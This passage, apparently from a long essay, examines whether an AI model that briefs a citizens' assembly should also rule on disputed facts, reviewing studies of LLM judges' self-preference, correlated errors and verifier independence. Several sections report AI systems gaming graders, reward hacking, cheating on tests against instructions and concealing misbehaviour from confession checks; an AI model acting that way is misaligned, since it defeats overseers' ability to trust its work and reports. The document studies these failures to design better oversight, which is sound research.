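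The argument depends on tying pay to the decision. If the assembly could check the evidence and pay for each sound finding, one consultant would be enough. The model also assumes a separate decider who assesses without bias whatever evidence is submitted. The argument therefore supports hiring two opposed informers, but it doesn't show what goes wrong when an informer also makes the decision.

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) had 104 first-year law students act as attorneys and buy facts about a stabbing at a rising price. Some would earn more if their client won, while the rest had instructions to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision.

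When only a quarter of the facts favoured their side, partisan attorneys bought 24.5 or 27.5 facts on average, depending on whether they thought their opponent was neutral or partisan. Neutral attorneys bought 19 or 21.5. When the facts were evenly split or favourable, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many facts they bought.

Partisan attorneys also passed on facts selectively. On a scale from 0 (passing on facts in the proportions found) to 1 (slanting them as far as possible), they averaged between 0.81 and 0.97, while neutral attorneys stayed below 0.15. The extra digging can therefore mislead the judge. Where the facts split 25 to 75, the losing partisan bought 27.5 facts, about 7 of them favourable, and the winning partisan bought 17, about 13 of them favourable. A judge who heard only each side's favourable facts would think the split was roughly 35 to 65, which is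 closer than it was.

Damaska listed other drawbacks of leaving evidence to the opposing sides. One is that both sides may prefer to omit the same fact, so the judge never hears it. In the assembly, an advocate for the barrier and an advocate for a cheaper embankment might both have reason not to mention that moving forty houses would solve the problem. A neutral assistant has no reason to leave that option out.

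Nobody pays a deployed assistant by results, but developers do reward models in training. If they reward briefings that leave readers with a firm conclusion, they put the model in the position of the single consultant, who gains more from one good finding than from two that conflict. Dewatripont and Tirole's argument doesn't apply if developers instead reward briefings for finding what is true on each side.

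### Whether language models do the same

Barton explained the German results by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting ideas, which people relieve by playing one of them down. Nobody has good grounds for assuming that a language model feels this discomfort, but psychologists have another explanation that doesn't require it. Engel and Glockner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, describe "coherence shifts", in which people settle on the account that best fits the evidence overall, then give more weight to whatever supports it and less to the rest. Something similar could happen in a system without feelings, but experiments would have to test whether it happens in language models.

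A language model can also reach the same result more simply, because its own briefing may still be in the conversation. If the briefing includes a figure of 40%, the model rereads that figure every time a member raises the subject.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues gave models tasks such as writing code or solving maths problems, either all at once or piece by piece over a conversation. Performance was 39% lower on average when the details were spread over a conversation. The models often guessed a full solution too early and then relied on that guess as more details came in, which is close to what Fuller feared from judges. When the researchers put the same pieces into a single message, most of the loss disappeared.

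Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues tested commitment more directly in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025). A model chose between two answers to a factual question, received advice from another model along with that adviser's stated accuracy, and then made a final choice. The researchers sometimes hid the first answer from the model that had given it, which no one can do with a human judge. Models were more confident in their first answer, and less willing to change it, when they could see it than when it was hidden.

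The same models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed. So if a member disputes the 40%, the assistant might keep the figure because it is already in the conversation, or drop it because someone objected. Neither response would depend on whether the years after construction really were dry. Fuller's argument predicts only the first error. The models in both experiments are well behind those now in use, and newer ones may differ in either direction.

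If a model sticks to its earlier answer because that answer is still visible, the simplest remedy is a new session that doesn't contain it. This resembles the 1941 committee's remedy, which separated staff within one agency. Using a different company's model is closer to what Congress did with the National Labor Relations Board in 1947. As Mintz recounts, Congress went further than the committee by giving investigation and prosecution to a separately appointed General Counsel and leaving the board to decide. If prejudgment is the only concern, a new session of the same model should be enough. There are other reasons to use a different company's model, such as a model's possible preference for its own writing, that don't depend on what the model remembers.

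What a new session reads can still bias it. If the chair pastes in the briefing and asks whether the 40% is right, the model, even one from a different company, is in much the same position as the German judges who had read the prosecution's file. Passing on only the sources, without the conclusion, is better, but the first session chose those sources, perhaps while following its early theory. If it never looked for rainfall records, they will be missing. The model that rules therefore needs to run its own search, starting from the disputed claim and the member's objection, and to read any documents the members want to add.

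To tell these problems apart, an assembly's organisers could take past disputes with known answers and have the model rule on each under three conditions: after writing the briefing itself, after reading the same briefing in a new session, and after a new search with no briefing. Running the assistant only with and without its briefing would not be enough. More errors after writing the briefing than after reading it would point to commitment, and only that difference would count against letting the informer rule. More errors after reading the briefing than after a new search would mean that the briefing misleads whoever reads it, including a separate judge.

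## Self-preference: whether models favour their own material

If models favour their own writing even when nobody tells them whose it is, a new session of the assistant may favour the briefing that an earlier session wrote, and the chair will need a different model to judge factual disputes.

*Self-preference* means that an LLM judge rates its own output higher than its quality warrants. A judge that picks its own answer isn't necessarily biased, because the answer may be better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question with authorship hidden. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also ranked its answers first overall.

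### Separating bias from merit

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, proposed a measure of self-preference that accounts for the quality of the model's answers. Their DBG score is the share of comparisons in which a model picks its own answer, minus the share in which gold-standard judges pick it.

Suppose the assistant and a rival model answer the same 100 questions. The gold-standard judges prefer the assistant's answer on 60 of them, and the assistant prefers its own on 70. Its DBG score is 70% − 60%, or 10 percentage points. If it had preferred its own answer on 60, its score would be zero, even though it chose its own answer more often than the rival's.

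The correction can change whether a model appears to favour itself. In one comparison, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers 52.3% of the time, while Meta's Llama 3.1 70B preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. The gold-standard judges preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated itself, even though the first two figures alone suggest a slight self-preference.

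Early tests had no such correction. The best known, by Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng in 2024, used news summaries. Park and Choi (2026) recount in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* that models in this test could recognise their own text, and that the better a model was at this, the more it favoured its own text.

Chen and colleagues drew 500 examples each from a set of everyday requests, a translation test and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, because judges often favour an answer for its position. On the everyday requests, small models looked far more biased than large ones. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had a DBG score of 41.7 points, while one with 14 billion scored 2.1. Style seemed to account for part of the bias. When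 another model rewrote both answers in the same style, one small Llama model's score fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

The gold standard was a vote of three other models, and it agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 comparisons. A DBG score of two or three points may therefore not be meaningful, but a score of 40 needs an explanation.

### Guessing that looks like favouritism

This may be because the smallest models were choosing at random. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad will pick its own answer about half the time. If the gold-standard judges prefer that answer only 8% of the time, the model gets a DBG score of 42 points without favouring its own answers.

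Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested whether judges' apparent bias towards their own answers was really self-preference. They took comparisons in which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, and replaced that answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question. They counted as self-preference only the extra probability that the judge assigned to its own bad answer. They repeated four earlier studies this way, using 37,448 comparisons in all. About 90% of the apparent bias also appeared when the judge was rating another model's bad answer.

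On the data from Chen and colleagues, the order of the Qwen models reversed. The smallest gave its own losing answers an average probability of 49.8% and other models' losing answers almost exactly the same, as it would if it were guessing. The 32-billion-parameter model was a better judge, giving its own losing answers only 22.3%, but it showed a real self-preference, since it gave them 11.9 points more than other models' losing answers.

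The 2024 finding did not hold when checked. On the same kinds of news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own inferior summaries about 18 to 23 points less probability than they gave other models' inferior summaries. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so this result also depends on a model's judgement.

### Style and labels

Researchers can also separate self-preference from merit by comparing only answers of similar quality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two models score 20 other models' answers to 100 everyday requests, and kept only pairs whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 then compared its own answer with a similarly rated one, in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs. When neither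 answer was its own, it picked a designated answer both times in 43.4% of pairs. Yang and colleagues measured its bias as the difference, 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −22.9 points, meaning it favoured other models' answers. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias.

The 43.4% baseline doesn't cancel out general preferences, such as one for long answers, although it was meant to. It includes every pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the designated one. The baseline therefore equals half the share of pairs on which the judge chooses consistently, whatever the judge prefers. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself.

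Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by having the more biased judges choose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority verdict. This cut the bias by 31.5% on average.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the influence of writing style by having ten models repeatedly choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences, rather than write prose. The models' choices were still distinctive enough for a simple program to identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with 10% by chance. The ten models then rated all the selections without knowing which model had made each one.

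Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher scores on average, but some models' selections also scored well with almost all the other models. Chae and colleagues adjusted for this and for how harshly each judge marked. After they also excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the remaining self-preference was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale. With those two judges included, it was 0.18 points, but another analysis of all ten that let the bias vary between judges found no significant average effect.

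Telling the judges who had made a selection did change their scores. Chae and colleagues labelled some selections "your own selection" and others the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. Judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher under the "own" label than under the "other" label, and who had actually made it had no significant effect. For research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of ten but lowered feasibility scores.

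In the medical study, by contrast, Ansari and colleagues found that naming the model behind each answer slightly *reduced* self-preference. The labels may differ in effect because "your own" is unambiguous, while a judge may not connect a product name with itself, and names carry reputations. If so, a chair who asks the assistant "is your figure right?" is using the riskier wording. A chat transcript may act like the "your own" label, since it marks the briefing as the assistant's earlier turn, but Chae and colleagues tested only explicit labels.

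### A shared taste for model-written text

A judge may also prefer the assistant's text because it sounds like a language model, whichever model wrote it. In a 2025 experiment by Walter Laurito and colleagues, five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. All five had also written descriptions, so the results show how often each model chose its own descriptions and those of the other four.

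Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed those choices to test whether models favour their own text. He adjusted for some models writing descriptions that every judge likes, and for some judges liking model-written text in general. After these adjustments, models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than predicted, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so the true difference may well be zero. The models' shared preference for model-written text was much larger. For products, all five models chose GPT-4's description over the human one between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose it 36% of the time.

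The test had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point premium, so a large one is unlikely for these models. However, the models all date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin also discloses that he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

If models' preference for model-written prose extends to factual disputes, it puts an assembly member who challenges the assistant's briefing at a disadvantage that changing the judge won't remove. The briefing is in polished model prose, while the member's objection may be two hurried sentences. Another company's model might prefer the briefing for the same reason the assistant would.

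The medical study, by contrast, found self-preference in all eight models. They ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, out of a possible seven. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average bias was about half as large when the models judged simulated consultations instead of single answers.

Żatuchin's study and the medical study both control for quality by comparing how different judges treat the same text, so their results probably conflict because of what the models were judging. The product descriptions all drew on the same facts, whereas two medical answers can recommend different treatments. A model that treats a particular warning as essential will include it in its own answer and mark down answers that leave it out. Ranking eight answers also requires finer distinctions than choosing between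 a human text and a model's. The medical study used newer models too. Neither study shows how much each of these differences matters.

Raw scores can hide self-preference. GPT-5.6 Terra marked strictly, scoring its own answers 0.75 points out of five lower than the other judges did, but it still favoured itself, ranking those answers 2.22 places higher than the others did. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study shows only that each model disagreed with the others about its own work, not which of them was right.

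Self-preference can also extend to models trained on a judge's output, and developers often train new models on text written by existing ones. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained two small models on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had those three judge the results. In four of the six pairings, judges clearly favoured the models that had learned from them. On average, they gave those models win rates 16% to 28% above the mean of the win rates the two judges in the pairing gave. The other two pairings showed almost no effect.

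Models may also favour text from other models by the same developer, though the evidence is uneven. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) kept judges from scoring their own output and still found a preference of 3.4 to 8.4 points for the judge's own model family, according to Żatuchin's review. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two judges favoured their own families by 3.8% and 2.6%, while a third marked its family down by 2.8%. An assembly that wants a second model to judge factual disputes should therefore choose one from another developer and, if it can find out, one that wasn't trained on the first model's text.

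### What the tests show about disputed facts

Most of these experiments had models judge which text was better, whereas the chair wants to know whether a figure is right. A few used questions with known answers. In tests by Roytburg and colleagues, self-preference almost disappeared on maths problems but not on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. There, Qwen2.5-72B was 19.3 points more likely to choose its own wrong answer than another model's wrong answer, and Llama 3.3 70B was 23.3 points more likely, though these figures come from only 50 and 58 questions. On TruthfulQA, three smaller models showed a bias of 9 to 12 points.

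Those models might have favoured their own answers only because they rated the conclusions as correct. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers from other models that reached the same wrong conclusion as the judge. The results were similar, though less precise, so the wording or reasoning also seems to matter.

Żatuchin's review covers two more tests that bear on facts. Guey and Bougault used a program to check whether revisions had followed instructions. They found no self-preference in four mid-range models, but their test could have missed an effect smaller than 13 points. Tan and colleagues gave models a question with two passages, one found by search and one written by a model. By Żatuchin's calculation, models favoured passages they had written themselves by an extra 14.8 points. He points out that such a passage restates information already in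 the model, so the test can't separate a model's preference for its own text from agreement with the contents.

In none of these experiments did a model rule on a figure it had put into a briefing. The chair can remove the influence of labels and much of the influence of style by having someone state each position in one plain sentence, without names, such as "The barrier cut flood damage by 40%" and "Part of the fall came from dry years." But if the assistant wrote 40% because it had learned something false in training, it will probably still judge 40% plausible however the claim is worded.

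### When one model writes and grades

The effects can build up when a model's grades determine what it does next. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had small Qwen models answer school maths problems, grade their own answers without an answer key, and then train on those grades. The answer format left no room for working, which kept accuracy low. In the main test, the share of answers the model marked as correct rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were actually correct stayed at about 20%.

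To confirm that self-grading was the cause, Zhou repeated the training but rewarded the model for matching the right answer. Accuracy rose by about three points, and the model's grades did not inflate. When the model graded itself, it had learned to write wrong answers that looked right.

How much a grader can overstate a model's accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong. If the model gets 20 of 100 questions right, the grader can overstate its accuracy by at most 80 points, and in Zhou's test the gap reached 74. If the model gets 90 right, the gap can be at most 10. The problem did not appear on TruthfulQA, where the model started at 89%.

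*Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews training methods that treat a model's most common answer to a problem as the correct one, reports a more extreme case. In one run, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward kept rising.

Some evidence suggests that combining the roles makes errors more harmful. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) found that using the same parameters to answer and to grade amplifies the harm from unreliable grades. But separating the roles does not eliminate the problem. In Zhou's test, a panel of judges from three model families unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models against separate, fixed judges in 12 combinations. The judges accepted more answers as training continued, but accuracy never rose by more than four percentage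 points.

Changing the procedure did work for Zhou. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, down from 71.9% with the same model. This worked because the model could solve about 93% of those problems on its own. An assembly could copy the method by having the judge estimate the barrier's effect from the flood records before it sees the 40% figure. This would help much less if the records were missing or the model made the same mistake each time.

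Scores can also mislead when an assistant revises its work without any training. Suppose it drafts 20 versions of the briefing and keeps the highest-scoring one. Scores vary partly by chance, so that draft is probably lucky as well as good, and its score will overstate its quality even if the grader is impartial. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studied models revising instructions, rescoring the first and final versions on 64 fresh test items removed this bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. Rescoring still requires an accurate grader, because a second grader that shares the first one's bias will also overstate the gain, as *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) shows.

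Many developers already avoid relying on a model's judgement. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) examined 50 published procedures for having AI agents repeat and check their work. Seventy percent relied mainly on automatic tests or fixed rules, and 22% relied mainly on a model's judgement. Macedo advises that when a model must judge, it should not be the model that did the work.

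A different model may still lack the evidence it needs. Park and Choi had an agent repeatedly edit a website's sign-up pages to attract more users, and measured the results with simulated visitors. The agent called all 54 of its changes improvements, but 56% of them had no benefit or made things worse. A separate, stronger model read the pages and edits and judged such changes. It rejected 38% of the real improvements, and 44% of the changes it accepted had made things worse. On another task, where the finished work contained everything needed to check it, the judge stopped accepting changes that brought no improvement. This was a small pilot, but the 40% dispute resembles the sign-up task if the rainfall records are missing from the briefing.

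## Shared error: when a second system is independent of the first

A judge with none of the biases described so far can still be wrong about the barrier. Suppose the assembly brings in another company's model, which has not seen the briefing and has no preference for its prose. Suppose also that the other town's council once put the 40% figure in a press release, hundreds of websites repeated it, and both companies trained their models on those websites. The second model will probably confirm the figure, and the member who disputed it will face two systems instead of one.

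### What agreement is worth

Suppose the informer and the judge each get 10% of yes-or-no claims wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10% of 10%, which is 1%. If the errors are correlated, the share is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where *p* is each system's error rate and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both systems err on exactly the same claims.

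The formula follows from scoring each system 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. Each score has variance p(1 − p), and the two scores have covariance P − p², where P is the chance that both systems are wrong. Their correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by the variance, so P = p² + ρp(1 − p). When p is 0.1, both systems are wrong on 6.4% of claims at a correlation of 0.6, and on 10% at a correlation of 1.

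The table applies this to 1,000 claims, of which the informer gets 100 wrong.

| Correlation of errors | False claims the judge upholds | False claims the judge rejects | True claims the judge rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.6 | 64 | 36 | 36 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The judge makes 100 wrong rulings in every row, as many errors as the informer, so an assembly that simply adopts those rulings gains no accuracy, however independent the judge is. Independence helps because members can find more of the informer's errors by checking the claims on which the two systems disagree. With independent errors, they disagree on 180 claims, including 90 of the informer's 100 errors. At a correlation of 0.6, they disagree on only 72 claims, and 64 of the informer's errors go unnoticed. A second system is worth having if it is more accurate than the first, or if someone investigates when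 the two disagree.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random guessing would give 33%. Models from the same company matched more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

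The overlap was even greater in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models had the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Those percentages show how often wrong answers match, but Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation in the formula. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better, on 400 pairs for which a benchmark supplied the correct choice. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.56, close to the 0.6 in the example, and the models erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

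The problem may get worse as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will mostly agree even if their errors are unrelated. The measure divides the agreement beyond what independent models would show by the maximum possible excess. Across more than 100 publicly downloadable models, the researchers found that more capable models were more similar to other developers' models. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even those outside their own family and after adjusting for accuracy.

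The evidence is mixed on how much choosing another developer reduces the overlap in errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Among leading models, Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between three Gemini models (0.40) as between models from different companies (0.42). The correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07, but the small models were right on just 66% of pairs. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok achieved as a panel of three.

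Adding judges to a panel soon stops helping if their errors are correlated. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and at that correlation no number of judges would be equivalent to more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time.

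### Degrees of separation

The smallest change the chair can make is to tell the same assistant, in the same conversation, to act as a strict fact-checker. There is little evidence that this helps. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model look for them. A second review in the original session scored 21.7% on a measure that rewards finding errors and penalises false alarms, while a review in a fresh session scored 28.6%. However, a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly worse than the fresh-session review.

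A fresh session can catch what the first one overlooked. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small software services and tests for them. The code worked, but the tests skipped some subtle cases. A fresh session of the same model then wrote its own tests. The fresh session's tests were more reliable at catching 11 of 46 planted faults, the first session's were more reliable on one, and there was no difference on the other 34. Similarly, a fresh session might ask about rainfall when the assembly's assistant had not.

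A second check by the same model is less useful when the model lacks the knowledge to get the answer right. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images and then check the answers in fresh sessions. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers, and each was more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors. When they answered again without seeing their first answer, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time. Zhou's remedy of having the judge commit to its own answer first worked on school maths, but it may therefore fail on harder questions.

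Asking a narrower question worked better. Jin and colleagues had a model identify a visible detail that would distinguish two possible answers, then had a fresh session look for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers but also rejected 12.1% of the correctly accepted ones. The assembly could similarly ask how much rain fell in each year before and after construction, instead of asking whether 40% is right.

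A different model has different training. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. Checking improved accuracy least when a model checked its own solutions, more when another model from the same family checked them, and most when a model from a different family did. The benefit also shrank as the two models' solutions became more alike.

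*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a later experiment with the same 30 files, found no significant difference between GPT-5.4 and a fresh session of Claude, but the two found partly different errors. Together, one review by each found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews. Two GPT-5.4 reviews were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining different models. A cheaper Gemini model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song could not verify all the records of Claude's reviews, which weakens the comparison.

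Switching to a check that does not use AI, such as a hydrologist or a program that recalculates the figure from flood records, increases independence the most. But the check is independent only if it uses different evidence. A hydrologist who looks the figure up online may find the same press release.

### Who calls the judge, and what rewards it

Sion and April distinguish three kinds of independence, adapting an engineering standard for checking critical software. *Technical independence* means the verifier does not share the builder's conversation, reasoning or files, and may also mean using a different model. *Managerial independence* means the builder's own process does not start, configure or stop the verifier. *Incentive independence* means the verifier's objective does not depend on the builder's success.

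Error correlation concerns only technical independence. Suppose the assembly's assistant decides when to consult another company's model, writes the question and chooses which documents to send. The two models may be very different, but the arrangement has no managerial independence. If the supplier also trains the judge to keep customers satisfied with the assistant, the arrangement has no incentive independence either. An assembly can easily provide managerial independence, because the chair can ask the question and the members can choose the documents.

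### Auditors from the same vendor and from another

Direct comparisons have not settled whether the judge should come from another company. Sion and April also tried using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to verify Claude's software. GPT-5.5 did worse than a fresh session of Claude on 13 of the planted faults and better on none. They tested only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may simply have been worse at the task.

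Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested CrossAudit, a system that requires the model writing a program and the model auditing it to come from different vendors. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short programs, and Dong selected 110 that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, along with 150 that passed both. Each auditor read every program eight times, and Dong counted a program as caught if an auditor called for blocking it on any reading.

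OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra caught 30.0% of the faulty programs and blocked 16.0% of the correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same vendor as the writer, caught only about 3.6% of the faulty programs and blocked 3.3% of the correct ones. This is not clear evidence of leniency towards a related model, because Sonnet criticised more programs than Terra but seldom rated the problems serious enough to block one. When Dong counted any criticism, however minor, Sonnet criticised 59.1% of the faulty programs and 34.0% of the correct ones, compared with 34.5% and 19.3% for Terra.

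The two auditors also ran with different randomness settings, which affect how much eight readings can add, so Dong's comparison does not isolate the effect of the vendor. A judge's record on similar disputes, including how often it rejects true claims, is a better guide for an assembly than which company made it.

### Letting code compute the verdict

In CrossAudit, models raise objections, but ordinary code applies fixed rules to determine the result. If a programmed check fails, the code blocks the work whatever the model concluded. If only the model objects, the code either blocks the work or refers it to a person, depending on the project's settings.

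*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to a wider range of tasks. Models break the work into claims, propose checks, run them and review the evidence, but only fixed code can issue a pass. The model that sets the requirements for the final result never has access to the work, so the work cannot influence those requirements. A check that fails to run cannot count in the work's favour.

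Sun and colleagues tried this on 36 computing tasks, each with five attempts, some successful and some not. The system ranked a successful attempt first, or tied for first, on 30 of the tasks. The same underlying model did so on 24 when it scored the attempts directly. Models still choose the checks and interpret the evidence, so their mistakes limit how accurate the final code's results can be.

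Fixed checks also miss some errors. Dong tested them on scientific reports. Code caught all 49 reports that did not match their source files, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared in the log, the results file and the report. A model auditor flagged 23 of those 25, 21 of them for a sound reason, usually after working out the result itself. It also flagged 12 of 74 reports that were supposed to be correct, although eight of those flags pointed to real defects that Dong had introduced by accident.

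Code that accepts its inputs unchecked can pass on a person's mistake. In *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning*, İşcan (2026) had a small model read requirements for machinery and propose which sensor reading to use and whether it counted as positive or negative. A fixed program released a proposal only if it could derive both facts from the text. The model proposed complete plans for 21 of 22 requirements that had no valid answer, and the program rejected all 21. None of the 83 plans it released in the main test was wrong, though one of 146 in later tests was. But when İşcan simulated users who gave wrong answers about missing facts, the program released the wrong plan in 169 of 431 cases.

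An assembly could have a program calculate the percentage from two damage totals, which would remove any dispute about the arithmetic. The calculation could not show whether the totals were complete or the years comparable.

### One model with two rewards

Researchers have also tried to separate the roles within one model. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to follow its answer with a report on whether it broke instructions or took forbidden shortcuts. The training rewards the report only for honesty, and the report never affects the reward for the answer. If a model cheats on a coding test and admits it, it keeps the reward for passing and earns another for the confession. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average.

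The model could learn to lie in its confessions too, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is the easier way to earn the reward for confessions. A model that has fooled a test can show exactly how it did so, and a grader can check that admission more easily than the original work. OpenAI trained a model's answers and confessions against the same weak grader, which was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the grader in its answers, for example by labelling sentences with false word counts, but its confessions became more accurate.

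In Sion and April's terms, this provides incentive independence without technical independence. The same parameters produce the answer and the confession, and the model can draw on its earlier internal processing when it confesses, which Barak and colleagues suggest may help it report what it did. That access does not help when the model is unaware of a mistake, and OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion. An assistant trained this way might admit that it never opened the study behind the 40% figure, but if it had learned a false figure in training, it would not know there was an error to confess.

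A confession also informs, since someone else must decide what to do about it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the reporter further by putting it in add-on parameters that stay off while the model writes its answer. Training the reporter therefore can't change the answers, but the reporter uses the same underlying model and probably shares most of its gaps in knowledge.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

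Systems can also come to make the same mistakes because of what they read while working. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. When agents using GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents had a shared record of their teammates' earlier code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Later agents in effect treated the wrongly accepted code as a precedent.

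A better judge only partly solved the problem. Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved one of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats then cheated themselves, nearly all after seeing a cheat labelled rejected. One likely reason is that a rejected cheat still shows how to pass the test.

Starting again with a new agent helped more. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%. The behaviour also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

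Vaid's agents were writing code, not ruling on facts, so judges may be harder to influence. But if the assembly's assistant and its judge both read a log of past rulings, one wrong ruling could mislead both in later disputes. Organisers can reduce that risk by letting members, but not the judge, read the log, and by removing rejected figures from the material for later briefings.

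## Persuasion and framing: how the informer shapes what gets decided

Prejudgment, self-preference and shared error can make the assistant's ruling wrong, and its briefing can also change what members believe before anyone asks for a ruling. Even if every sentence in the assembly's briefing is accurate, the assistant still chose to open with the 40% figure, leave the dry years until page nine, and call the other town's barrier "proven". By the time a member objects, most of the others may have made up their minds.

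If the assistant then rules on the objection, nobody else checks whether the briefing was slanted. This argument against combining the roles assumes that an AI can change people's minds by informing them, that people can't easily correct for this themselves, and that a separate judge would catch some of the slant. The third assumption has the least evidence.

### How far an AI can move opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 language models about a political issue. They told each model to persuade the person of a particular position, and people rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after. On average, the conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with people who had no such conversation. A month later, people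 who had talked to GPT-4o still showed about 40% of the original effect.

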